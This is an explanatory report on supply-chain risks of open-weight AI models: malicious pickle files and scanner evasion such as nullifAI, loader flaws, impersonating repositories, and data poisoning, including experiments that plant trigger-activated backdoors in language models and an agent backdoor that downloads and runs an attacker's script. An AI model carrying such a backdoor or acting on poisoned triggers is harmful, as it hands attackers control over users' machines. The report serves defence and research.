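# Supply-chain risks of openly released AI models: data poisoning, weight tampering and output variability

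## What a released model contains and how it differs from a software library

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model outputs. Developers build these models into products much as they do open-source libraries, which are packages of reusable code that programmers publish for others. In both cases, the developer uses something that strangers made from materials other strangers supplied. Security specialists call this sequence of makers and materials a supply chain. A supply-chain attack alters a component before it reaches the people who rely on it.

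Most open-weight models reach their users through a model hub, a site where people publish and download models. The dominant hub is Hugging Face, which the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy in September 2026 for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), said the site had more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies. The number of public models on the site rose from 2.43 to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on one of Hugging Face's own reports. Of those models, 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in total, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

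### The files in one download

A model release is everything that a developer publishes together as a model. A typical example is OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, a fairly small language model stored on Hugging Face as a 41.3-gigabyte folder with a record of every change. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes a function in Transformers, the company's software library for running models, that downloads and loads a model's weights and configuration in one call.

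Nearly all the bytes in the release are weights, stored in safetensors files. The first two files are 4.79 and 4.80 gigabytes, according to the release's listing on Hugging Face. The release also includes `config.json`, a 1.81-kilobyte file that records the number of layers, the vocabulary size and similar dimensions. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes this file as the blueprint of the model.

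The guide *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) points out that the configuration does not fully define the computation, and that the names of the blocks of numbers in a weight file are only conventions until code interprets them. What a downloaded model computes therefore depends partly on the library that loads it, which the user usually gets from another source. Some releases also include Python files that can run on the user's machine when the model loads.

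A chat template and a tokenizer prepare the user's words for the model. The chat template turns a conversation into the single text that the model reads, and the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model handles as numbers. The template is a short program written in Jinja, and Hugging Face's *Template writing* explains that this language allows code much like Python. A typical template labels each message with its speaker, marks where the message ends, and can add the label that prompts the model to answer. OpenAI's developers changed their template after the first upload, and the file grew from 15.9 to 16.7 kilobytes. People who downloaded the same model on different days may therefore have different templates.

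The remaining files are a set of default settings for generating text (165 bytes), a license, a usage policy and a model card, which is the description shown on the model's page. Model cards usually cover intended uses, evaluations and known risks. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, observe that cards are often vaguer about training data and that nothing prevents a publisher from lying in one. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026), a study of how software projects reuse models, also notes that many models lack clear documentation of their training data, license and version.

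A reviewer can read only a small part of OpenAI's release. The model card, license, usage policy, chat template and two settings files total about 37 kilobytes, roughly a millionth of the download. The tokenizer adds a long but legible vocabulary, and almost everything else is numbers.

### How those files come about

Developers begin with data, which for a language model is a very large collection of text. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model is good at continuing such text. The result is a "base" model, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of helpful answers. Quantization then stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on smaller hardware. OpenAI quantized most of the weights in gpt-oss-20b, which runs within 16 gigabytes of memory.

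The last step is to upload the model. According to Hugging Face's *Sharing*, this requires an account and an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. Anyone who obtains the token can publish under the account's name, within the limits of the token's permissions.

Many models are handled by several developers before a user downloads them. Adapting a model costs far less than pretraining one, so people who could never afford pretraining adapt someone else's model instead. A model made from another by fine-tuning, merging or quantization is called a derivative. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face by the summer of 2026, according to a report that Constellation Research quotes, and the number was growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. By December it had passed 170,000, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported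 in *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The summer report names Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune versions of other developers' models, as one of the largest sources of derivatives. A company that runs Unsloth's version of a Qwen model depends on Unsloth's handling of the files as well as on Alibaba's training.

### Open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. According to Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Models*, it requires the developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. An open-weight release need only include the weights, so it may not meet this definition, although people often call any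 downloadable model "open source".

Few models meet the full definition. In May 2025 Legaltech News listed five that the Initiative had validated: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. DeepSeek's R1 has an MIT license that lets anyone use and change it, but it was not among the five because the company did not release the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information that the definition requires. It also describes one full release, by a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and published its weights, data and training code.

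The difference matters for security because an outsider would need the data and code to check how a model was made. Even the stricter standard does not require a reproducible build, which anyone can repeat from the source to get exactly the same bytes. A "substantially equivalent" model may behave much like the original even if every weight differs. An outsider who trained one would learn that the training process works, but still could not be sure that it produced the published file.

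### Training as a build process

Meiklejohn and colleagues compare the supply chains of models and software part by part. They treat the training code as the counterpart of a library's source code and the training data as roughly a subset of its dependencies, the other packages that go into it. Training corresponds to the build, which turns source code into a finished package, and the trained model corresponds to that package.

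In slides for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Meiklejohn and colleagues set a standard list of places where an attacker can interfere with software beside the equivalent list for models. The table groups their eight points into six and adds the cases from their paper.

| Stage | Attack on a library | Attack on a model | Cases and openings in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Unauthorized change to the code, break-in at the code repository, or a build from altered code | The same, with training code as the target | None specific to models |
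| Dependencies | A compromised package | Poisoned data, a compromised pretrained model or a compromised framework | Several attacks on the frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow |
| Build | Interference with the build | Interference with training | ByteDance's dismissal of an intern for interfering with training, reported in October 2024 |
| Upload | An altered package | An altered model | 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face |
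| Distribution | A compromised package registry | A compromised hub | An opening for a malicious insider |
| Use | A user's choice of a bad package | A user's choice of a bad model | More than a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face; models under names that imitate well-known organizations |

Research on attacks against models has concentrated on the training data, but poisoned data is only one part of one row in the table. An attacker with a stolen access token can compromise a model without touching the data.

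The comparison with a software library is weakest when it treats training data as a dependency. A library's dependency normally keeps a name and a version number, so a developer who learns that version 2.1 is bad can switch to version 2.2 and rebuild in minutes. A document can't be swapped out of a trained model this way, because any influence it had is spread through the weights. Rebuilding the model without it means paying for another training run.

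A derivative model depends on the model it was built from. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) represents the supply chain as a pair S = (C, D), where C is the set of components (computing resources, tools, datasets, models and applications) and D is the set of dependencies among them. These include dependencies between models, which can pass on vulnerabilities and biases. Most of the tools are open-source software, so the user of a model also takes on the ordinary risks of software libraries.

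### The argument that library methods do not suffice

Many security writers conclude that models need more than the methods that protect libraries. Brian Fox, a co-founder of Sonatype, which sells supply-chain security, gives a popular version in Computer Weekly's *The hidden security risks of open source AI*. Checking a conventional component is like reviewing a blueprint, Fox writes, whereas a model is a black box whose data is too large to audit and whose behavior is too variable to test exhaustively. The argument is easier to assess as four premises and a conclusion:

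1. A reviewer can read a library's source code and work out what it will do. Weights offer no comparable text.
2. Anyone with the source can rebuild a library's package and compare it with the published one. Users of an open-weight model usually lack the data and the training code, and could seldom afford the training.
3. A library normally gives the same result for the same input, so a test that passes today tells the user something about tomorrow. A model may answer the same request differently each time, and it accepts any text as input.
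4. When somebody finds a flaw in a library, a maintainer corrects the faulty lines and publishes a patch. A flaw in a model has no lines to correct, and retraining may change other behavior along with it.

If all this is right, review, rebuilding, testing and patching each protect the user of a model less than the user of a library, and models need more than the methods that suffice for libraries.

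Wang and colleagues' description of current practice fits the last two premises. For open-source software, they list unit tests and code review as quality assurance, and bug fixes and vulnerability patches as maintenance. For language models, they list performance evaluation, bias assessment and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) as quality assurance, and retraining, fine-tuning and monitoring as maintenance. Few of the methods for language models end in a plain pass or fail, although the difference in practice does not prove that they are weaker.

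The premises can fail separately. If a developer published all the data and code, and training produced the same bytes each time, the second premise would no longer hold for that model, but the first would be unaffected. The argument also applies only to methods for finding out what the bytes will do. Checksums, signatures and well-protected accounts show who published which bytes, and they work on a file of weights as they do on any other file. Fox's advice fits this reading, in that companies should scan models, check data sources and manage updates as they would for any critical component, and then take further measures.

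### Objections from the record of software

Each premise compares models with libraries, so a critic can object that it overstates how closely libraries are checked. Few users read the code of the libraries they install, let alone that of those libraries' dependencies. Many packages arrive as compiled binaries, which are hard to read, so users trust whoever built them. Review has also missed serious attacks. In 2020 attackers placed a backdoor in the build process of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and the company's signed updates delivered it to customers.

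The case of xz Utils, a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems, is even more awkward for defenders of open code because everything in it was public. A contributor spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust, then added a backdoor in 2024. Part of it was in binary test files, and part was in a build script that appeared only in the release archive. No reviewer caught it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long.

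Readable code does not keep an attack small, either. Melina Beykou's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary for the British defense institute RUSI, describes the Shai-Hulud attack of 2025. The attackers compromised a handful of widely used packages, and routine updates spread the malicious code to up to 25,000 projects.

These cases weaken the claim that review protects library users in advance, but less so the claim that readable code helps once somebody becomes suspicious. After Freund raised the alarm, other engineers could analyse the code, establish that two versions contained the backdoor, and return to an earlier one. Users who had never read the code benefited from one person's attention. The four premises are therefore better read as claims about what a capable investigator could establish and repair. Models and libraries may not differ much in what the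 average user bothers to check. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, found no provenance checks in the recurring patterns of code that used models with known security flags.

In its 2024 essay *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argues that the security of open models can benefit from lessons learned in software. CISA separates harms that the person running a model intends, such as a cyberattack, from harms that this person wants to avoid, such as a vulnerability in a model that an infrastructure operator uses. Public debate has focused on intended harms, but CISA considers unintended harms equally deserving of attention and easier to reduce, since the people who run the model want the protection to work. It urges model hubs to adopt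 the security principles that already guide npm and PyPI, the JavaScript and Python package registries, and asks toolmakers to make a model's components traceable.

CISA's optimism depends on developers training on public data or in a publicly verifiable way. Outsiders can then study the model and gain confidence that it contains no backdoor, much as they can with open code. CISA concedes that when the developer withholds the data, users have "only a limited ability to understand, verify, or mitigate any vulnerabilities". Mozilla's count suggests that this is the case for most prominent releases. For these models, CISA puts the responsibility for safe outputs on the developer, so users have to rely on the developer's assurances instead of checking for themselves. Beykou sees a similar limit in the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components. The US government has promoted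 these inventories since 2021, but many of an AI system's dependencies are invisible to the organization that deploys it, and some change continually.

Meiklejohn and colleagues consider the most reasonable view opposing theirs to be that supply-chain risks are not the most urgent problems of open models, that the tools are still changing too fast to standardize protections, and that workable protections would cost too much. They reply that signing models is cheap and that hubs can introduce it without waiting for the frameworks to settle. This addresses cost and timing, but their only evidence of urgency is the attacks so far, most of which are of kinds already familiar from software registries, such as malware, imitated names and leaked credentials. The ByteDance case shows that an insider can interfere with training, but their example of a model on a hub that spreads chosen falsehoods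 came from researchers who wanted to prove it was possible.

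## Code that runs when a model is loaded

Most of the malware found on model hubs runs when the model is loaded. To load a model, a program reads its files and rebuilds the model in memory. With some file formats, this step can run code that the publisher put in the files. The code has the same permissions as the user, so it can copy passwords and documents or give an attacker control of the machine. The attack does not involve the weights, and the model may work normally afterwards.

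### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in way to save objects to a file, and PyTorch, a leading framework for building models, relies on it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a sequence of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. Most do routine work, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. Others import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Stored values alone cannot always restore a complicated object, so Python also records a function that rebuilds the object and calls it on loading. Ordinary pickle does not restrict which function is called, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

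Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer replacement. A safetensors file holds the weights and the labels needed to find them, so the loader has nothing to execute. GGUF, a common format for quantized models, also stores only data.

A safetensors file holds a model's weights but not the code that defines its structure, which has to come from somewhere else. The format therefore doesn't protect against malicious Python files in the same release or flaws in the library that reads the configuration. It also doesn't detect tampering with the weights or the chat template.

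Replacing pickle does not make loading safe if the new format can still describe a program. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined the framework Keras and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Both store whole models as structured text and advertise safe loading. The paper reported six flaws that each let a crafted file run arbitrary code. In most of them, the text named components for the loader to import and connect, and the loader checked those names too loosely. The maintainers fixed all six. During the disclosures, Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary.

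### How common pickle still is

In 2024 *Models Are Codes* found that over 55% of the models in the Chinese company Ant Group's copy of Hugging Face used pickle-based formats. Kellas and colleagues counted only repositories (the folders in which a hub keeps model releases) with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and found that 44.9% contained a pickle file in March 2025. In the newest count, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 929, or 9.3%, of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Those 929 include releases from NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI.

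The difference between 44.9% and 9.3% is consistent with publishers of new models mostly choosing other formats while older models stay in circulation. It does not measure a decline, because the earlier figure covers repositories of every age.

Download figures exaggerate the exposure. Kellas and colleagues counted over 2.1 billion monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files, but about 1.7 billion of these were of repositories that also contained safetensors files. Publishers often leave the old pickle file in place after converting a model, and software that loads the safetensors version never runs the pickle file. Pickle files can also be reintroduced when other people fine-tune a model. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 were all originally released as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found derivatives of them to which the fine-tuners had added a pickle file of training settings.

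### What scanners catch

A scanner usually reads a file's instructions without executing them and compares the functions they name with a list of dangerous or permitted ones. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploads and shows the results on the model's page. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) lists PickleScan, general antivirus tools and products from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog among them. A restricted loader opens the file but refuses to call any function outside a permitted list. PyTorch has used such a loader, called weights-only, by default since version 2.6.

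Kellas and colleagues tested both approaches, along with their own restricted loader, PickleBall, on 84 malicious files (some real, some made for testing) and 252 harmless ones.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for listed functions in the file | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for a few suspicious operations | 40 | 0 |
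| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Permits a short fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permits the functions that the model's own library needs | 0 | 51 |

Five of ModelScan's nine misses used functions that were not on its list. The restricted loaders missed nothing, but they rejected many legitimate models, which also weakens security in practice. Flair, a text-analysis library, for example, turns off PyTorch's protection so that its models will load, which leaves its users dependent on scanners.

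Lists of functions work poorly for detecting malicious models because harmless models may call the same functions for different purposes. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). Among 8,859 recent pickle files with a scan result on Hugging Face, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Because about a third of these files carry the "caution" label, users have little reason to stop when they see it.

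A scanner's "safe" label can also be uninformative. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded working demonstrations of the Keras and Skops flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. Two of the Skops files were labelled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format, while harmless Keras models with a custom function that did nothing were labelled "Unsafe". *Beyond F1* (2026) shows that a published accuracy score can leave out files that a scanner failed to judge. ModelScan was right every time it gave a definite verdict, but it gave one for only 67 of 135 groups of test files. Another scanner, ModelAudit, raised false alarms on 60 of the 65 harmless groups.

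Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, conducted the largest recent search. They ran 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in the spring of 2026 and recorded what the models did to the operating system. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, and classed two as real-world malware. One of the two had gone undetected for three days and had been downloaded 108 times. ModelScan detected 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favors Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, because the 41 are the models it caught. ModelShield would miss code that does nothing harmful during the test.

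In the search, about one Hugging Face model in 2,600 was malicious. If pickle files are malicious at a similar rate, a scanner with PickleScan's false-alarm rate would flag more than 600 harmless files for each malicious one. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on their own test set, and would still flag about 18 for each malicious one. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) cites a much larger total, Protect AI's count of 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Each issue is a match with a scanner's rule, and harmless models also produce matches.

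### The nullifAI models

Attackers can also exploit differences between how a scanner and Python read a file. On February 6, 2025, the security company ReversingLabs (2025) reported finding two models on Hugging Face that used this technique, which it named nullifAI. Each contained code for a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker run commands on it. Hugging Face's scanner had marked neither as unsafe.

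The malicious instructions came at the start of a pickle file that was broken further on. Python runs pickle instructions one by one, so it would run the attacker's code before reaching the fault. ReversingLabs showed with its own test files that PickleScan stopped at the fault and reported an error without flagging the dangerous functions earlier in the file. The publishers had also compressed the models in an unusual format, which probably helped to hide them but also prevented PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them.

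That last detail suggests that few people, if any, were harmed. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a proof of concept because they did not imitate any popular release. It reported them on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to handle broken files. The Next Web's article of May 2026 describes nullifAI without giving its date, so readers could think the fault has not been fixed.

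### What trust_remote_code controls

The Transformers library already contains the code for common model designs. A developer who invents a new design has to supply Python files that contain the code for using the weights. The setting `trust_remote_code` determines whether Transformers may download and run those files. It is off by default, and turning it on gives the publisher's code the same access to the machine as any other program the user runs.

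*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share is small, but it has included prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1, the paper's example of a model that a user loads with custom code enabled.

This custom code is ordinary source code, which a reviewer can read before allowing it to run. Siddiq and colleagues ran four model-file scanners, including PickleScan and ModelScan, and got no findings in the code that runs during loading, because these tools mainly inspect saved model files. Bandit, a general checker for Python code, flagged something in 2,824 of the repositories, although 78% of its findings concerned one low-severity coding habit. A review covers only the version that the reviewer read. A publisher, or someone with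 a stolen access token, can change the files later, so a careful user tells the library to load one fixed version.

### Flaws behind the safe settings

*Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* (Pluto Security, 2026) described a way for a model to run code even with `trust_remote_code` off. The attack used the model's configuration file, which most users would regard as a list of dimensions. Transformers copied every entry in this file into its internal settings, including some that outsiders were never supposed to control. One of these settings selected a kernel, a piece of optimized code for part of the model's arithmetic. Transformers could download kernels from Hugging Face and run them without checking `trust_remote_code`. A publisher could therefore make it run a malicious kernel without the user seeing a warning.

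Versions of Transformers released between August 29, 2025 and early March 2026 had the flaw. Pluto Security reported it on February 23, and Hugging Face released a corrected version on March 4. The release notes mentioned a security fix in one line and gave no severity. The official vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), appeared on May 24 with a severity of 7.8 out of 10, and Pluto Security published its account on June 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model load* (2026). For almost three months, users could install the fix but had little indication that it was urgent. Vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations near the end of May.

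Pluto Security counts 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions, but far fewer people were at risk, because an attack also required the victim to have an optional package, `kernels`, and to load a malicious model. That package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security argues that machines with `kernels` tend to be valuable targets, such as company servers that hold cloud credentials. However, its example of an engineer whose credentials are stolen is hypothetical, and the company cites no attack that used the flaw.

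OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) records a separate flaw in Transformers, in which the configuration of one type of model could override the user's refusal to run remote code. In April 2025, PyTorch's weights-only loader turned out to have a flaw that let a crafted file run code despite the restriction. These settings still block the simplest attacks, but they are reliable only if every code path in a large library enforces them.

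Users seem to trust the settings more than this record justifies. Digregorio and colleagues showed two nearly identical pieces of Keras code to 53 people who had experience loading or sharing models. 83% worried about arbitrary code when safe mode was off, compared with 15% when it was on. The sample was small and partly recruited through social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, but the same people responded very differently to the two settings.

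### False names and abandoned names

An attacker who can persuade people to run a program does not need a flaw in a file format. On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Its publisher had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). Using safetensors or leaving `trust_remote_code` off would not have protected users, because they ran the script themselves.

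The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Pluto Security cites the download figure as evidence of how far a crude attack can spread, but HiddenLayer, which discovered the repository, considers the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. Nobody has established how many people ran the script. Popularity on a hub is poor evidence of safety because an attacker can fake it.

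HiddenLayer also found nearly the same script in six repositories under another account. Most of the repositories were named after derivatives of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Some of the attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of an earlier campaign that used imitation packages on the npm registry, which suggests that the same people may attack the supply chains of both AI models and software packages.

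Abandoned names create a less noticeable version of the problem. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's name and the model's name. In September 2025 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reported that when a publisher deleted an account, someone else could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Any program that still used the address would then download the new files. The same could happen after a model changed owners, because Hugging Face's redirect from the old address to the new one stops working once someone else takes the old name.

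Unit 42 researchers registered abandoned names and got their own code to run inside Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services whose catalogs included models from Hugging Face. A user can prevent the substitution by storing a private copy of the model or by requesting one exact version, identified by a hash computed from its contents. The hash works because someone who takes over a name cannot produce different files with the same hash.

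### Compromised frameworks and dependencies

A safe model file offers no protection if the software that loads it is malicious. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called `torchtriton` to the public registry PyPI. PyTorch's experimental "nightly" version depended on a package of the same name from PyTorch's own server, but the standard installer downloaded the public copy instead. For about five days, people who installed the nightly version on Linux could receive a program that collected system information and private keys. The stable version was unaffected, and the PyTorch team renamed the dependency.

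In March 2026, attackers compromised the PyPI package of LiteLLM, a library through which one program can call many companies' models. The Next Web reports that the attack may have exposed 500,000 credentials, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Meta suspended some of its AI data work. Soon afterwards, PyTorch Lightning, a library that organizes training, distributed for 42 minutes a program that steals credentials. A company that waits a few days before installing new releases would probably have avoided that attack.

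These were ordinary attacks on software libraries that happened to serve AI developers. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) describes a variant specific to AI, in which an attacker adds innocent-looking code that makes a model easier to fool. A monitor that looks for stolen files or strange network connections would not detect this code. Gao and colleagues also studied discussions in the 50 leading machine-learning projects on GitHub and found about as much awareness of supply-chain security as in other software projects.

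### Where library defenses are enough

The established defenses against compromised frameworks apply unchanged: pinning versions, checking hashes, and waiting before adopting new releases. Pinning also protects against reused names and later changes to custom code, if the first version was sound. Impersonation is an old problem on package registries, and users can avoid it by following a link from the developer's own site instead of trusting a search result or a trending list. Maintainers of a loading library can fix flaws in its code, as Hugging Face did within ten days.

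The four premises from the previous section therefore barely apply here. A scanner can list a pickle file's instructions without running them, and a reviewer can read a Python file. The harder problem is that users expect a model file to contain only data, so an engineer who would never run an unknown installer may load an unknown model on a machine that stores company passwords. Weight files in the Safetensors format do contain only data. For everything else, Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated environment with no valuable credentials and no unrestricted internet access. Isolation is less convenient, and it protects only while the model stays isolated. Code that waits until the model moves to a production server will run there with whatever access the server has.

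Recovery also works as it does for ordinary malware, and it takes much more than replacing the model. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the fake OpenAI script on Windows to wipe the machine, change every password and key stored on it, and move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet created on a clean device.

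## Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker places material in the training data so that the trained model will behave differently. The effect is stored in the model's weights, whereas a malicious model file does its damage when someone loads it. The developer can release the poisoned weights as a safetensors file, and a file scanner will find nothing wrong. The developer may also be a victim who never learns of the attack.

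Poisoning is deliberate, unlike the biases that models pick up from ordinary text. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, instill a false belief or a preference, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

General damage takes the most poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of language models, one on clean text and one on text with a corrupted share ε, and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

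perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th of N tokens. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law, roughly Cεᵃ, where C and a varied with model size and training length. The damage therefore shrinks with the poisoned share of the data. A developer who evaluates the model would also notice a large loss of quality. Beliefs and backdoors are easier to hide because they affect only a few topics or inputs.

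### How outsiders get text into training data

Developers collect much of their pretraining data from the public web, where anyone can publish. For years, research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an outsider could do so.

One poisoning attack uses expired domain names. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user of the dataset downloads the images separately. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. Carlini and colleagues bought several such domains and served no images from them. Over six months, they counted more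 than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a local simulation, altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The second method exploits Wikipedia's published snapshots, which many developers use for training. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before the process reaches it, and the snapshot will keep the edit after volunteers have removed it from the site. By a conservative estimate, this could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, although bans and limits on editing would lower the figure in practice. Carlini and colleagues also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the domain method, and found none.

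Wikipedia makes up only a tiny part of current training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, which exist all over the web. They estimated the probability that a comment reaches the final training data as a product of three steps:

- 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent web crawl had comments.
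- The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments that the researchers inserted into copies of such pages.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language, format and quality.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate rests on simulated comments and on the filters of one open dataset, Dolma 3. It also leaves out spam protections that the researchers could not see in the saved pages, so the real number of attempts could be much higher. Advertisements did not work for this purpose because crawlers do not extract their text.

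### The 250-document experiment

An outsider's chance of success depends on how much poisoned data the attack needs. Researchers used to express this amount as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer, since 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could place. Souly, Rando and colleagues challenged that view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), using the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning at the time. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

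The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a training budget efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset. For each combination, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three random seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

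The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behavior because they could measure it in a base model, without fine-tuning. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text was visibly degraded.

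With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed. The 13-billion-parameter models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, yet the same number of documents had about the same effect. The poisoned share was extremely small:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

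420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model with the standard 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data.

A second set of experiments tested whether poisoned data could make a model switch from English to German after the trigger. To save money, the researchers resumed training from a half-finished copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, and much less on their share of the data. Models needed more poisoned examples when these were concentrated in a few batches, possibly because learning the behavior takes multiple separate weight updates.

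In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate, which measures how often the trigger produced the backdoor behavior. Without the trigger, the models still refused, and their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

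One plausible reason for the difference from general damage is that corrupted text can make a model worse at everything only if it outweighs all the clean text, which keeps pushing the weights the other way. A nonsense trigger, however, appears nowhere in the clean text, so adding more clean text does little to change what the model has learned about it.

### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor in an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. This is far more dangerous than producing gibberish after an odd phrase, which is mostly a nuisance. The attacker can change the script at any time, so one planted association gives lasting control over what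 happens on the victim's machine.

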